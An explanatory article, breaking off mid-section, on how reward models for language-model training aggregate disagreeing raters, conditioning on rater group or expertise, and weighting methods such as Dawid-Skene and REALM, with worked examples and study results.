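# Reward models conditioned on raters' expertise or identity, and who selects the raters

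## How a reward model turns many raters into one score, and what conditioning changes

A reward model is a machine-learning model that predicts which of two responses human raters would prefer. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, train a reward model on raters' choices and use its scores to shape what the language model writes. Raters often disagree, but a standard reward model still gives each response a single score. A conditioned reward model also takes as input whose judgment to predict, whether an expert's, a group's or one person's. The same response can then score well for one group of raters and badly for another, so somebody has to decide which score applies to a given request.

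### From raters' choices to a trained language model

The standard method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) breaks it into three steps. First, developers take a model that has learned to continue text from the internet and train it on example answers until it responds to questions. Next, they collect preference data by having raters read two responses to the same request and pick the better one, and they train the reward model on a large set of these choices. Finally, the language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely.

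RLHF is now only one part of the training that follows pretraining on internet text. Developers also train models on tasks whose answers a program can check, and AI systems supply some of the preference judgments that people used to give. According to Lambert, leading companies still guard their data on human preferences as a competitive advantage. Most of the people who provide these preferences for the best-known models are paid professionals, and it is unclear whether they apply the company's instructions or their own values.

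To turn choices into scores, developers rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which Ernst Zermelo proposed in 1929 and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered in 1952. Write r(x, y) for the reward, the score of response y to request x. The chance that a rater prefers response y₁ to response y₂ is then

P(y₁ over y₂ | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)])).

When two responses have equal rewards, a rater has a 50% chance of preferring either one. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a gap of 2.2 gives it 90%. The chance depends only on the gap, so adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change it. Training adjusts the rewards to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible.

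The formula assumes that raters are interchangeable, that they all judge by the same underlying reward, and that they disagree only because they sometimes make mistakes. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that this works well where raters mostly agree. Where they have different views of what a good response is, the training procedure settles the conflict by a rule that no one chose.

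### A worked example

Suppose a user asks about a medicine. Response D gives the dosing range. Response R gives no figures and refers the user to a doctor. Nurses make up 20% of the raters and prefer D 90% of the time; the other 80% of raters prefer D 30% of the time. (The numbers are invented.)

A pooled reward model learns from all raters' choices without regard to who made them. Suppose D wins 90% of comparisons in a group that supplies 20% of the data, and 30% in the group that supplies the rest. In the pooled data, D wins 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 30% = 42% of comparisons. The Bradley-Terry formula turns that share into a reward gap of ln(0.42/0.58), or −0.32, so R gets the higher score. Fitting each group separately gives D the higher score in the smaller group and R the higher score in the larger one.

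| Whose choices | Share preferring D | Reward gap, D minus R | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All raters, pooled | 42% | −0.32 | R |
| Nurses | 90% | +2.20 | D |
| Other raters | 30% | −0.85 | R |

The pooled figure describes neither group: nurses strongly favor D and the other raters clearly lean toward R, but the average looks like a mildly undecided population. The pooled figure also depends on recruitment. If nurses made up more than a third of the raters, D would win without any rater changing their mind.

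The final training step can then enlarge a small gap. Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the trained model close to the one they started from, and a setting, β, controls how strongly training favors high rewards. In the ideal case that Halpern and colleagues describe, the trained model gives each response with a probability proportional to its starting probability times exp(β × reward). If the starting model gives D and R equally often, then with β at 1 the trained model gives D 42% of the time, which happens to match the share of raters who prefer it. With β at 10, it gives D only about 4% of the time.

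### Pooled training as a vote

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when raters differ, training on their pooled preferences implicitly ranks responses by Borda count. Under this voting rule, each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate earns one point for every rival that the voter places lower. The candidate with the most points wins, and this is also the candidate with the highest average share of votes against its rivals.

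At the best fit, each response's average predicted chance of winning equals its average share of wins in the data, which is its Borda score. A higher reward always means a higher predicted chance of winning, so ranking responses by reward gives the same order as ranking them by Borda score.

Borda count is the same as majority vote when there are only two responses, but the two methods can pick different winners when there are three or more. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, give an example with 23 voters and three candidates, A, B and C. C wins the Borda count with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20, even though C has the fewest first places and 13 of the 23 voters prefer B to C. On the same ballots, one other respectable voting rule elects A and another elects B. Borda count tends to reward the response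 that most people find tolerable, and Halpern and colleagues note the old complaint that this favors bland responses over distinctive ones.

The proof assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs and a reward model that can give each response any score. Real reward models have limited data and must use the same parameters to score every response, so they match the proven result less closely. The 2026 survey describes cases in which a simple reward model trained this way ranks a response lower even though every rater prefers it. The result also changes when developers take a majority vote on each pair before training, as many do. It then follows the Copeland rule, which counts how many head-to-head contests a response wins. In the medicine example, a majority label from a large panel would record a win for R and discard the 42%.

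Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on raters' choices, most often by direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO rests on the same Bradley-Terry assumption, so it does not avoid the issue. *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules* (Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero, 2026) shows that DPO ranks responses as Borda count does when every rater ranks all the responses and the starting model assigns them equal probability. The paper also shows that the probabilities DPO assigns violate two voting principles that the standard probabilistic version of Borda satisfies, so the two methods are not fully equivalent.

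A count of votes mostly misses how much each answer matters to the voters. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises high-school students on college admissions, with 80% of its raters from high-income families. Most of these raters would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention it less. The minority loses information it needs to pay for college, while the majority gets only a slightly tidier answer. The same thing happens in the medicine example. If the nurses' preference for D rises from 90% to 99%, their reward gap more than doubles, to +4.60, but the pooled share preferring D moves only from 42% to 44%, and R still wins. A rule that averaged the two groups' gaps, weighted by group size, would have switched to D.

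Averaging strength of preference is an imperfect remedy, though. The same paper proves that comparisons alone do not, in general, contain enough information to recover that average, and it warns that catering to whoever feels most strongly could be dangerous.

They also tested pooling on real data. In a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, raters had picked the more helpful response in half of the pairs and the less harmful response in the other half. The researchers trained reward models on each half and on the whole, then had them score one safe and one harmful response to each of a set of jailbreak prompts (requests worded to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer). The model trained on helpfulness labels scored the harmful response higher on 52.4% of the prompts. The model trained on harmlessness labels did so on 3.7%, but it was no better than chance at judging which answers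 to ordinary requests were helpful. The pooled model fell in between, at 25.1%. These raters differed in the instructions they received rather than in who they were, but in either case, whose standard a reward model follows can determine whether it scores a harmful response above a safe one.

### Adding a condition

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects raters' choices and never reaches the reward model. Conditioning brings some of it into view. A conditioned reward model is a function r(x, y, z), which scores response y to request x as the rater or group z would. Poddar, Wan and colleagues, in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, put it into the Bradley-Terry formula with no other change:

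P(y₁ over y₂ | x, z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y₁, z) − r(x, y₂, z)])).

The input z is the condition. In the medicine example, one model can give a gap of +2.20 when z is "nurse" and −0.85 when z is "other rater".

An expertise condition makes a reward model predict the judgment of people with a certain level of knowledge. A group condition does the same for people who share a trait, such as nationality or political outlook. An individual condition does so for one person, whose judgment the model may have to infer from a handful of earlier choices. In *PAL*, Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024) write a separate reward function for every user. They observe that a model built only from one person's data would be little help in predicting anyone else's judgment, so practical methods share most of the model across people.

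"Nurse" could be either an expertise condition or a group condition, and the difference affects when to follow nurses' preferences. If nurses prefer D because they know the dosing range is safe to state, the other raters are missing something, and there is a case for following the nurses whoever is asking. But if nurses prefer D because they need the figure at work, their preference is a good guide for nurses and a poor one for everyone else. The 90% is the same in both cases, so we can't tell from the choices alone which explanation is right.

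Conditioning can also make scores misleading to compare across conditions. Poddar and colleagues found that models of this type can learn rewards on very different scales for different users, because a choice between two responses shows which one a rater prefers but not by how much. A reward of 5 under one condition need not mean more approval than a reward of 3 under another. To fix this, they replace the raw reward with the predicted chance that a response beats the alternatives, which always lies between 0 and 1.

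Unlike a pooled reward model, a trained conditioned model cannot score anything until something sets z. The selector is the person, rule or program that sets z for a given request. It might be the user picking from a menu, a company that fixes one group for its whole product, or software that guesses z from the conversation. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) sketches a mixed arrangement. Developers train several language models, each on its own reward function, and for each request the system picks the one that best fits a preference the user has declared.

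### Three meanings of pluralism

Researchers often call such systems pluralistic, a word that covers at least three aims. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes them.

Overton pluralism means the model presents all the reasonable answers to a question together. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions the public finds acceptable at a given time. Asked about the medicine, such a model would give the dosing range and also advise seeing a doctor. Distributional pluralism means the model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would, so D would appear in 42% of replies. Steerable pluralism means someone can set the model to reflect a particular group's or person's values faithfully, so it would give D under the nurses' condition and R under the other.

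Ordinary training seems to work against the distributional kind. Sorensen and colleagues compared models' answers to opinion questions with those of people in the United States, using a distance that is 0 when the two sets of answers match exactly. After alignment training, the distance rose from 0.37 to 0.53 for the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA2 and from 0.36 to 0.52 for Google's Gemma. These models are small by today's standards, but the increase is what one would expect from a procedure that can turn 42% into 4%.

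Conditioned reward models mainly serve the steerable kind, which includes personalization to a single user, as *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) notes. Conditioning on a broad group can hide disagreement within it. In the example, one nurse in ten prefers R. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues point out that even raters who match on every recorded trait can disagree sharply. Sorensen and colleagues add that someone must decide which values a model may be steered toward, since hate speech also reflects a perspective.

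Whether conditioning improves on pooling therefore depends on whether the reward model can learn z well enough to score responses as real nurses would when z is "nurse", and on who sets z. In the medicine example, a user who types "I'm a nurse" can move the gap from −0.85 to +2.20, even if the claim is false.

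## How much a rater's group reveals about the rater's judgment

In the medicine example, nurses preferred the dosing answer 90% of the time and other raters 30% of the time, so whether a rater was a nurse accounted for a large share of the variation in choices, 24%. (That is the variance between the groups, 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.6², divided by the total variance, 0.42 × 0.58.) Conditioning on a group assumes that real groups differ in a similar way. For the traits that researchers usually record, such as gender, age, ethnicity and education, the differences are real but much smaller than in the example.

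### How far groups differ

To measure how judgments differ between groups, researchers need many people from each group to judge the same material. Lora Aroyo and colleagues released such a dataset, DICES, in 2023. In its smaller part, DICES-350, about 104 raters in the United States, balanced by age and ethnicity, judged the safety of 350 chatbot conversations. The larger part covers 990 conversations and has raters from more than one country.

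The DICES ratings differ only slightly by group. In *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the variation in different raters' labels for the same item each rater trait could account for. The most that any single trait accounted for was 1.7% in DICES, 2.6% in POPQUORN, a set of Reddit comments with offensiveness ratings, and 6.2% in D3CODE, whose raters come from 21 countries. They also compared pairs of raters and found that two raters gave the same label 63% to 71% of the time overall, depending on the dataset. Whether the two belonged to the same group changed that rate by at most 3.1 percentage points.

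Both measures make groups look more alike than they are because they depend on the square of the difference between the groups. For example, two groups might be the same size, with half of all raters calling a comment offensive. If the share who call it offensive differs by d between the groups, the group label accounts for a fraction d² of the variation in ratings, and the agreement rate is d² higher for two raters from the same group than for two from different groups. An agreement gap of 3.1 percentage points therefore corresponds to a difference of about 18 points between the groups (0.176² = 0.031), such as 59% and 41%.

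A difference that size would matter to a company that wants to know which group objects more, but it helps much less in guessing what one person thinks. Someone who always guesses the group's majority answer would be right 59% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin flip.

### Training models on one group's ratings

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025, presented at AAAI in 2026) tested whether group differences carry over into a trained model. The researchers recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five responses to gender-related requests, scoring them from 1 to 5 on toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. The responses came from a small model without safety filtering, so some were openly offensive. About three people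 rated each response, and their ratings differed 85% of the time.

Men's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were 18% lower than women's. The abstract says men rated responses "18% less toxic", but the 18% comes from an odds ratio of 0.82. If a woman had a 50% chance of calling a response toxic, a comparable man would have a 45% chance. Conservatives' odds of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness were 27% above liberals', and Black participants' odds were 44% above White participants'. Neither politics nor ethnicity made a significant difference to toxicity ratings, and country made no significant difference to any of the five ratings. Seven of the supplement's 70 comparisons with a reference group were statistically significant. People within a group also disagreed considerably. On a scale where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, agreement on toxicity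 was between 0.33 and 0.44 within the six groups that the researchers used for training.

The researchers then used DPO to train seven small open models on one group's ratings at a time, with equal amounts of data from each group, and had the language model GPT-4o-mini score the models' responses. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1, than models trained on men's. Emotional-awareness scores were 0.049 higher after training on liberals' ratings than on conservatives', and 0.046 higher after training on White participants' ratings than on Black participants'. In each case, the group that had rated responses more harshly produced the models that scored better. Differences between groups' ratings therefore carried over to the trained models, but the effects were small. Training on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242, about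 seven times the difference between the models trained on women's and men's ratings.

How the researchers combined the ratings mattered more than whose ratings they used:

| What the model learned from | Labels per response | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Every rating | about 3 | −0.242 |
| The average rating | 1 | −0.229 |
| The majority's rating | 1 | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating | 1 | −0.146 |
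| Unanimous ratings only | none for about 85% of responses | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that majority voting throws away information contained in raters' disagreement, because keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than voting did. Having three times as many labels might explain part of the advantage, but averaging also leaves one label per response, and it did nearly as well as keeping everything. The voting method is a likelier explanation. With three raters and five possible marks, there will often be no majority, and the researchers broke ties at random, which would explain why voting barely beat using a single rater. The result is a good reason to keep individual ratings, but it isn't evidence for conditioning on groups, because the models in all five cases learned from everyone's ratings without knowing who gave them.

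### Why group effects show up in averages and vanish in individuals

Wang and colleagues split a judgment into three parts. Let y be 1 if a rater calls an item offensive and 0 if not. For item x and a rater with traits z,

y = c(x) + δ(x, z) + ε.

The baseline, c(x), is the share of a broad pool of raters who would call the item offensive. The group deviation, δ(x, z), is how much that share differs among people with traits z. The residual, ε, is everything else about the rater's judgment, and it averages zero within the group. A model given only the item and the traits can learn at most the baseline and the deviation, not the residual.

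Suppose half of all raters call a comment offensive, and in one group 60% do. The baseline is 0.5 and the group deviation is +0.1. A member who calls the comment offensive has a residual of 1 − 0.6 = +0.4, and a member who doesn't has a residual of 0 − 0.6 = −0.6. Every member's residual is at least four times the size of the group deviation. The variance of the residuals, σ², is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24.

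Averaging the judgments of n members leaves the baseline and the deviation unchanged, because both are the same for every member. The residuals partly cancel. If they are independent, their sum has variance nσ². Dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n², so the average residual has variance σ²/n.

One rater's residual has a standard deviation of 0.49, about five times the group deviation of 0.1. Averaging 24 raters reduces the standard deviation to 0.10, as large as the group deviation, and averaging 100 reduces it to 0.05. If the 104 raters of DICES-350 divided evenly into five ethnic groups, each group would have about 21 people, so a group deviation of 0.1 on any one conversation would be hard to tell from noise.

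The derivation assumes that residuals are independent. Raters may share something that nobody recorded, such as the website that recruited them, which makes their residuals correlated. If the correlation between any two residuals is ρ, the variance of the average approaches ρσ² rather than zero as n grows. Even with a correlation of 0.05, hiring more people from the same website can't bring the standard deviation of the average below 0.11, which is slightly more than the group deviation in the example.

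Wang and colleagues' experiments fit the formula. They had nine language models predict raters' labels, with and without each rater's demographic profile. For individual raters, the profile raised balanced accuracy, on which guessing scores 50%, from 58.7% to 58.9%. It reduced mean squared error from 0.263 to 0.230 for group averages and from 0.191 to 0.132 for averages over all raters.

Better knowledge of how groups differ can't be the main reason for the last of these gains, because group deviations roughly cancel in an average over everyone. Wang and colleagues found that the profiles also improved the models' estimates of the baseline, which shouldn't depend on who the rater is. Without profiles, the models predicted that under 10% of raters would object for 37% of items. With profiles, that share fell to 27%, closer to the true figure of 17%. Including any profile seems to make a model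 predict more disagreement, so part of the apparent benefit of knowing the rater's group is a correction to the models' overconfidence.

The models learned more about how a group's judgments deviate from its usual leaning when they first wrote out how the rater's group might read the post. Even then, they beat chance by less than 4 percentage points at predicting whether a group would judge a particular item more or less harshly than that leaning suggested.

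### Learning about the rater instead

Since most of the variation lies between individuals, a model might do better to learn about each rater directly than to rely on the rater's group. For example, developers can give each rater an arbitrary identifier and let the model learn that person's habits from past ratings. Matthias Orlikowski and colleagues compared the two approaches in 2025 and, according to *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026), found that demographic labels predicted a rater's judgments less well than the rater's own past annotations.

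A detailed demographic profile can also accidentally identify an individual rater. Occhipinti and colleagues use Orlikowski's data with four traits, which allow 144 combinations. The offensiveness ratings come from 251 people, so there are fewer than two raters per combination on average. A model trained on full profiles might appear to have learned how Asian women in their early thirties with graduate degrees judge comments, when it has only memorized one woman's ratings. To rule this out, researchers have to test the model on people whose ratings were not in its training data.

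Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, did so. They trained models on half of the raters in each dataset and tested them on the other half. A model received one of three descriptions of a rater:

- the rater's demographics;
- some of the rater's earlier ratings;
- a value profile, which is a short text that another language model writes after reading those ratings, describing values that would explain them.

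The researchers measured how much each description improved a model's predictions of the rater's other judgments. The model's loss on a judgment is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the rater's actual answer. The usable information in a description is the average loss without the description minus the average loss with it.

Earlier ratings helped most, and value profiles kept over 70% of the usable information in those ratings on all four large datasets. The gain from demographics was usually too small to be statistically significant. The exception was OpinionQA, a collection of US survey questions, where people's political affiliation was a good predictor of their political opinions. It was the only one of the five datasets with demographic information on which demographics beat value profiles. Profiles written by Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro helped on all four large datasets,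 but those written by two smaller models made no significant difference on DICES.

The same researchers then sorted raters into a few clusters and gave everyone in a cluster the same value profile. On the larger part of DICES, two clusters kept 60% of the usable information and predicted ratings better than the raters' country did. One cluster's profile mentioned a high tolerance for offensive language, and the other's mentioned a sensitivity to potential harm. With four clusters, each drew almost evenly from every demographic group. On OpinionQA, two clusters kept 51% of the information. The clusters there largely reproduced the divide between liberals and conservatives, although the method had no access to anyone's stated politics.

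Groups can therefore be informative when researchers base them on how people judge. But the system needs some ratings from a person before it can place them in a group, and a new user hasn't supplied any. Reward models fitted to individuals need the same kind of data. A value profile is also a guess, which may be wrong or may correctly identify something the person would have preferred to keep private.

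### Naming a group in the prompt

Demographic prompting, which takes fewer resources, means telling a language model which group to judge as. Occhipinti and colleagues tried it on 23 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and compared the models' ratings of offensiveness, politeness and intimacy with those of real raters. Their score is 1 when the distribution of a model's ratings on the five-point scale matches the group's exactly, and it falls as more ratings would have to move, or move farther, to make the two match.

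When the prompt named no group, the models matched White and college-educated raters best. Gender made almost no difference. Base models, which have only learned to continue text, matched every group's raters better when told to imitate that group. For instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained further to follow requests, the average effect of naming a group was close to zero. It improved the match with White raters and with men but worsened it with Black raters, Asian raters and women. The match worsened most on offensiveness. Telling a model to judge as a Black person lowered its match with Black raters by 0.074, and telling it to judge as a Black woman lowered the match by 0.087.

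To see why, Occhipinti and colleagues compared how far each group's average rating really lay from the average of all raters with how far the prompt moved the instruction-tuned models. Both are on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Task and group | Real difference | Shift after the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness, White raters | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Offensiveness, Black raters | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Offensiveness, women | +0.003 | +0.039 |
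| Politeness, Asian raters | −0.027 | +0.029 |

The models overestimated how much more offense Black raters take, and predicted that women would take more offense when there was almost no difference. For Asian raters, they shifted their politeness predictions in the wrong direction. The predictions seem to reflect stereotypes of each group more than its actual judgments.

These results qualify two of the earlier ones. Wang and colleagues report that profiles improve predictions of group averages, but their figure is an average over groups, so it could hide the same split between groups that gain and groups that lose. Ali and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to score emotional awareness. If its standards resemble White raters', as the defaults of these 23 models suggest they might, it would tend to give higher scores to the models trained on White participants' ratings. Human experts agreed with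 its scores 85% of the time, but they checked only 50 responses.

Reward models also match some groups' opinions better than others by default. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) audits seven open reward models, mostly in the third quarter of 2024. Elle had each model score every possible answer to survey questions from OpinionQA, converted the scores into probabilities, and compared these with the answers of 60 demographic groups. The order of the groups, from best to worst matched, was fairly similar across the seven models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The models best matched people from the American South with less formal education.

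That is nearly the opposite of the college-educated default that Occhipinti and colleagues found. The two audits covered different models and different kinds of question, so neither default is safe to assume for a new system. Elle's conversion of rewards to probabilities also has a weakness, because the scale of a reward is arbitrary. A reward model whose scores lie close together will produce nearly equal probabilities for all the answers, so it will appear closest to the groups whose members disagree most with one another.

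Elle also tried to steer the reward models toward a target group by adding one of three texts to the prompt: a short self-description by a member of the group, an instruction to answer as a member, or a survey question about the trait with the member's answer. None reliably improved the match with the group. The changes were statistically significant but small, with effect sizes between 0.064 and 0.148, and most reward models did better without the added text. All seven models are old by current standards and had learned a single pooled reward. A reward model that receives the group as an input during training has more opportunity to learn what the label means.

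### What a group label can support

A group label is enough to estimate a group's average rating if real members of the group supply the ratings. A company that wants to know whether a response offends women more than men could ask 100 women and 100 men. On an evenly split question, the standard error of the difference would be about 7 points, so an 18-point gap would usually be detectable. Asking a language model to answer as women and as men is not a substitute, because its answers may reflect stereotypes of each group.

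A group label is a poor predictor of one member's judgment. Suppose 59% of women and 41% of men object to a comment, and a selector sets the condition to "woman" because the user is a woman. The reward model then applies a judgment that 41% of women would reject. Applying the men's majority view would be worse across many users, since 59% of women would reject it. A product for a whole group may therefore have reason to use the group's average, but it has much less reason to tell a particular user that the result reflects her values.

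Political questions are an exception, because people's stated affiliation predicts their answers well. Expertise may be another exception. None of these studies compared people who know a subject with people who don't, and a nurse's view of a dosing range may differ from a patient's far more than women's views of a comment differ from men's.

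## Weighting raters by expertise

If nurses prefer the dosing answer because they know the range is safe, their choices are more reliable than other raters'. Researchers usually model expertise as this kind of reliability, assuming that one of the two responses is better and that experts pick it more often. This assumption suits a question about a safe dose, but not a question on which two raters can disagree without either being wrong.

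### Reliability in the Bradley-Terry formula

To represent reliability, researchers multiply the reward gap by a rationality parameter, β:

P(y₁ over y₂ | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)])).

This β describes a rater and is unrelated to the training setting of the same name. A β of 1 gives the ordinary formula. When the gap is 1, increasing β from 1 to 3 raises a rater's chance of picking the better response from 73% to 95%. A rater with a β of 0 guesses at random, and one with a negative β tends to pick the worse response. In this model, raters can differ in how often they make mistakes, but they all still have the same preferences.

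A rater's β also affects how much each choice counts in training. When the reward model scores two responses about equally, a choice between them shifts the gap between their scores in proportion to β. One choice from a rater with a β of 3 therefore shifts the gap as much as three choices from raters with a β of 1.

A single β per rater is too crude for most experts, because a nurse, for example, may judge drug doses reliably but guess about tax law. In *The Expertise Problem*, Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) replace it with a function, βⱼ(x, y₁, y₂), that gives rater j's reliability on each comparison. The title refers to the problem of deciding which raters to trust on each comparison.

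They tested the idea on two simulated tasks, in which a program balances a pole on a moving cart or makes a two-legged figure walk. Four simulated teachers compared short clips of the movements, and each teacher's β fell as the clips got further from its specialty. Picking the most expert teacher for each comparison, instead of a random one, raised the average final reward from 396 to 756 on the balancing task and from 259 to 890 on the walking task.

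The balancing result could be due to chance. Each average covers only five runs, and those runs varied so much that the gain is about 1.7 standard errors, compared with nearly 7 for walking. More importantly, the researchers gave the algorithm each teacher's true β for every comparison, which they acknowledge nobody has for real people. The experiment therefore shows the benefit of knowing expertise exactly, but not how to estimate it.

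Later work kept part of this assumption. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) assumes each teacher's β is known in advance. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and Wray, 2023) adds a cost for asking each teacher, so the algorithm has to choose when to ask a question and whom to ask.

A language model can also estimate how reliable each choice is. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, had a model judge how likely each choice was to reflect a known reasoning error, such as the gambler's fallacy, and lowered β when the likelihood was high. They built training data in which three out of four labels favored the biased answer. A language model answered 42.4% of test questions correctly before training on this data, 1.8% after training with a fixed β, and 67.6% after training with β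 set separately for each choice.

The labels were simulated, and the improvement depended on the judge's accuracy. For the four kinds of bias on which the judge did little better than chance, the gain was at most 1 percentage point. Still, the method recovered correct answers that most of the labels contradicted, which required knowledge from outside the labels. Horter and colleagues concede that letting a language model overrule people's stated preferences risks paternalism.

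### Inferring reliability from agreement

Developers seldom know how accurate their raters are, but they can infer it from how often the raters agree with one another. Suppose three raters independently answer many two-option questions, with accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong. The first rater therefore agrees with each of the others 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 58% of the time, while the other two agree with each other only 52% of the time. A developer can use this difference to pick out the first rater without knowing any of the right answers.

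However, raters with accuracies of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4 would agree at the same rates. To rule that out, a method has to assume that raters are right more often than wrong.

Once the accuracies are known, the best way to combine the votes is to weight each rater by the log-odds of being right, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the rater's accuracy. Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush proved this in 1982, according to *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013). The three raters get weights of 2.20, 0.41 and 0.41. If the first says A and the other two say B, A wins by 2.20 to 0.81. If A and B were equally likely beforehand, A is right 80% of the time in such cases.

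With these three raters, a simple majority vote would be right 79% of the time. The weighted vote is right 90% of the time because it always follows the first rater. It would take six raters with an accuracy of 0.6 to outvote the first rater. The proof requires the raters' errors to be independent. If six such raters had all learned the same mistake, they would still outvote the expert.

In 1979, Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that estimates the accuracies and the right answers together. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, apply it to preference data, where a rater can choose either response or call a tie. The method goes as follows:

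1. Make a first guess at the true label of each item, for example from the share of raters who chose each label.
2. Compare each rater with these guesses. For each true label t, estimate how often rater j gives label k. These rates, Cⱼ(t, k), form the rater's confusion matrix.
3. Estimate the true labels again. The probability that an item's true label is t is proportional to πₜ, the overall frequency of that label, times the product of Cⱼ(t, k) over the labels k that the raters actually gave.
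4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

Each round fits the labels at least as well as the one before, but the method can converge on a solution that isn't the best. A confusion matrix can also show more than a rater's accuracy, such as whether the rater calls too many ties.

Huang and colleagues ran the method on MultiPref, a set of 10,461 comparisons by 227 raters. They then trained a small open model with DPO, giving more weight to comparisons on which reliable raters agreed. The model's win rate on Arena-Hard, an automated test with difficult requests, rose from 43.7% to 46.6%. When they left out the reliability estimates but kept the rest of the procedure, the win rate was 42.5%.

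Part of the gain probably came from dropping contested comparisons rather than from finding experts. The share of comparisons that counted as ties rose from 12% under ordinary voting to 29%, and the researchers removed ties before training. When they instead removed the comparisons on which raters had reported the least confidence, the win rate rose to 45.2%, an increase about half as large as the full gain. The method also helped on a second dataset, HelpSteer2, which doesn't identify its raters, so the researchers treated the first label listed for each comparison as coming from one rater, the second as coming from another, and so on.

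### Learning expertise during training

Dawid-Skene needs several labels per item. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, estimate expertise while they train the language model, which works even when each item has only one label. They treat every label as a mixture of the model's own prediction and a random guess:

P(rater j gives label k | x) = eⱼ × P_model(k | x) + (1 − eⱼ) / K.

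Here K is the number of possible labels and eⱼ, between 0 and 1, is the rater's expertise weight. With two labels and a weight of 0.8, a rater is right 0.8 + 0.2/2 = 90% of the time on questions where the model is certain and correct. Training adjusts the model and the weights together to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. If the model can't predict a rater's labels, that rater's weight falls, and those labels then affect the model less.

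Ghiasvand and colleagues tested REALM on four datasets with real raters. These are its scores for the smaller of two models when the researchers kept every label, as the percentage of test items on which the model matched a reference label:

| Dataset | Ignoring who rated | Majority vote | Dawid-Skene | REALM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal attacks on Wikipedia | 84.6 | 84.9 | 91.6 | 93.5 |
| Toxicity on Wikipedia | 70.8 | 66.6 | 69.9 | 73.1 |
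| Sentiment of film reviews | 88.2 | 86.7 | 88.6 | 89.3 |
| Emotions in Reddit comments | 61.3 | 61.6 | 60.6 | 61.5 |

On the first three datasets, REALM beat the strongest alternative in all 12 tests, by 2.9 points on average. The Reddit dataset, GoEmotions, was a control. Its 82 trained raters were of similar quality, so there was little difference in expertise to find, and REALM came within half a point of the best alternative in every test.

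The first three datasets make the method look somewhat better than it would with an ordinary pool of raters. The researchers kept only the raters who agreed most and least with the reference labels, which makes good and bad raters easier to tell apart. For toxicity, the reference label is also somebody's judgment, so a "reliable" rater is one who shares that judgment.

With simulated raters on multiple-choice questions, REALM beat training that ignored the raters' identities in 152 of 162 tests, by 5.0 points on average. In the hardest setting, one rater was right 90% of the time and the other two were right 10% of the time. When all three labeled every question in a four-option science test, training on answers estimated with Dawid-Skene gave 19.4% accuracy, worse than guessing, while REALM reached 56.6%.

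Dawid-Skene used only the labels, most of which were wrong. REALM starts from a pretrained language model that can already answer some of the questions, which probably led it to favor the accurate rater. Starting from a pretrained model helps on science questions, but on questions of value it would favor raters who share the model's existing leanings, which match some groups' views better than others'.

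REALM also can't be used to train reward models as it stands, because it is suited to tasks with a fixed set of labels, such as "toxic" or "not toxic", rather than comparisons between free-form responses. Developers could recast each comparison as a two-option question, but the method is weakest with two options. On a two-option test of physical common sense, a rater who was right 90% of the time received a weight as low as 0.28, instead of the 0.8 the formula implies. The basic version is also limited to a single weight per rater, but an extended version learns a separate weight for each rater on each task.

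### When a minority disagrees consistently

All of these methods assume that each question has a right answer. Suppose ten raters judge a set of borderline jokes. Eight always say "safe" and two always say "unsafe". A simple version of Dawid-Skene, with one accuracy per rater, first gives each joke an 80% chance of being safe. It then uses that guess to estimate an accuracy of 0.8 for each of the eight raters and 0.2 for each of the other two.

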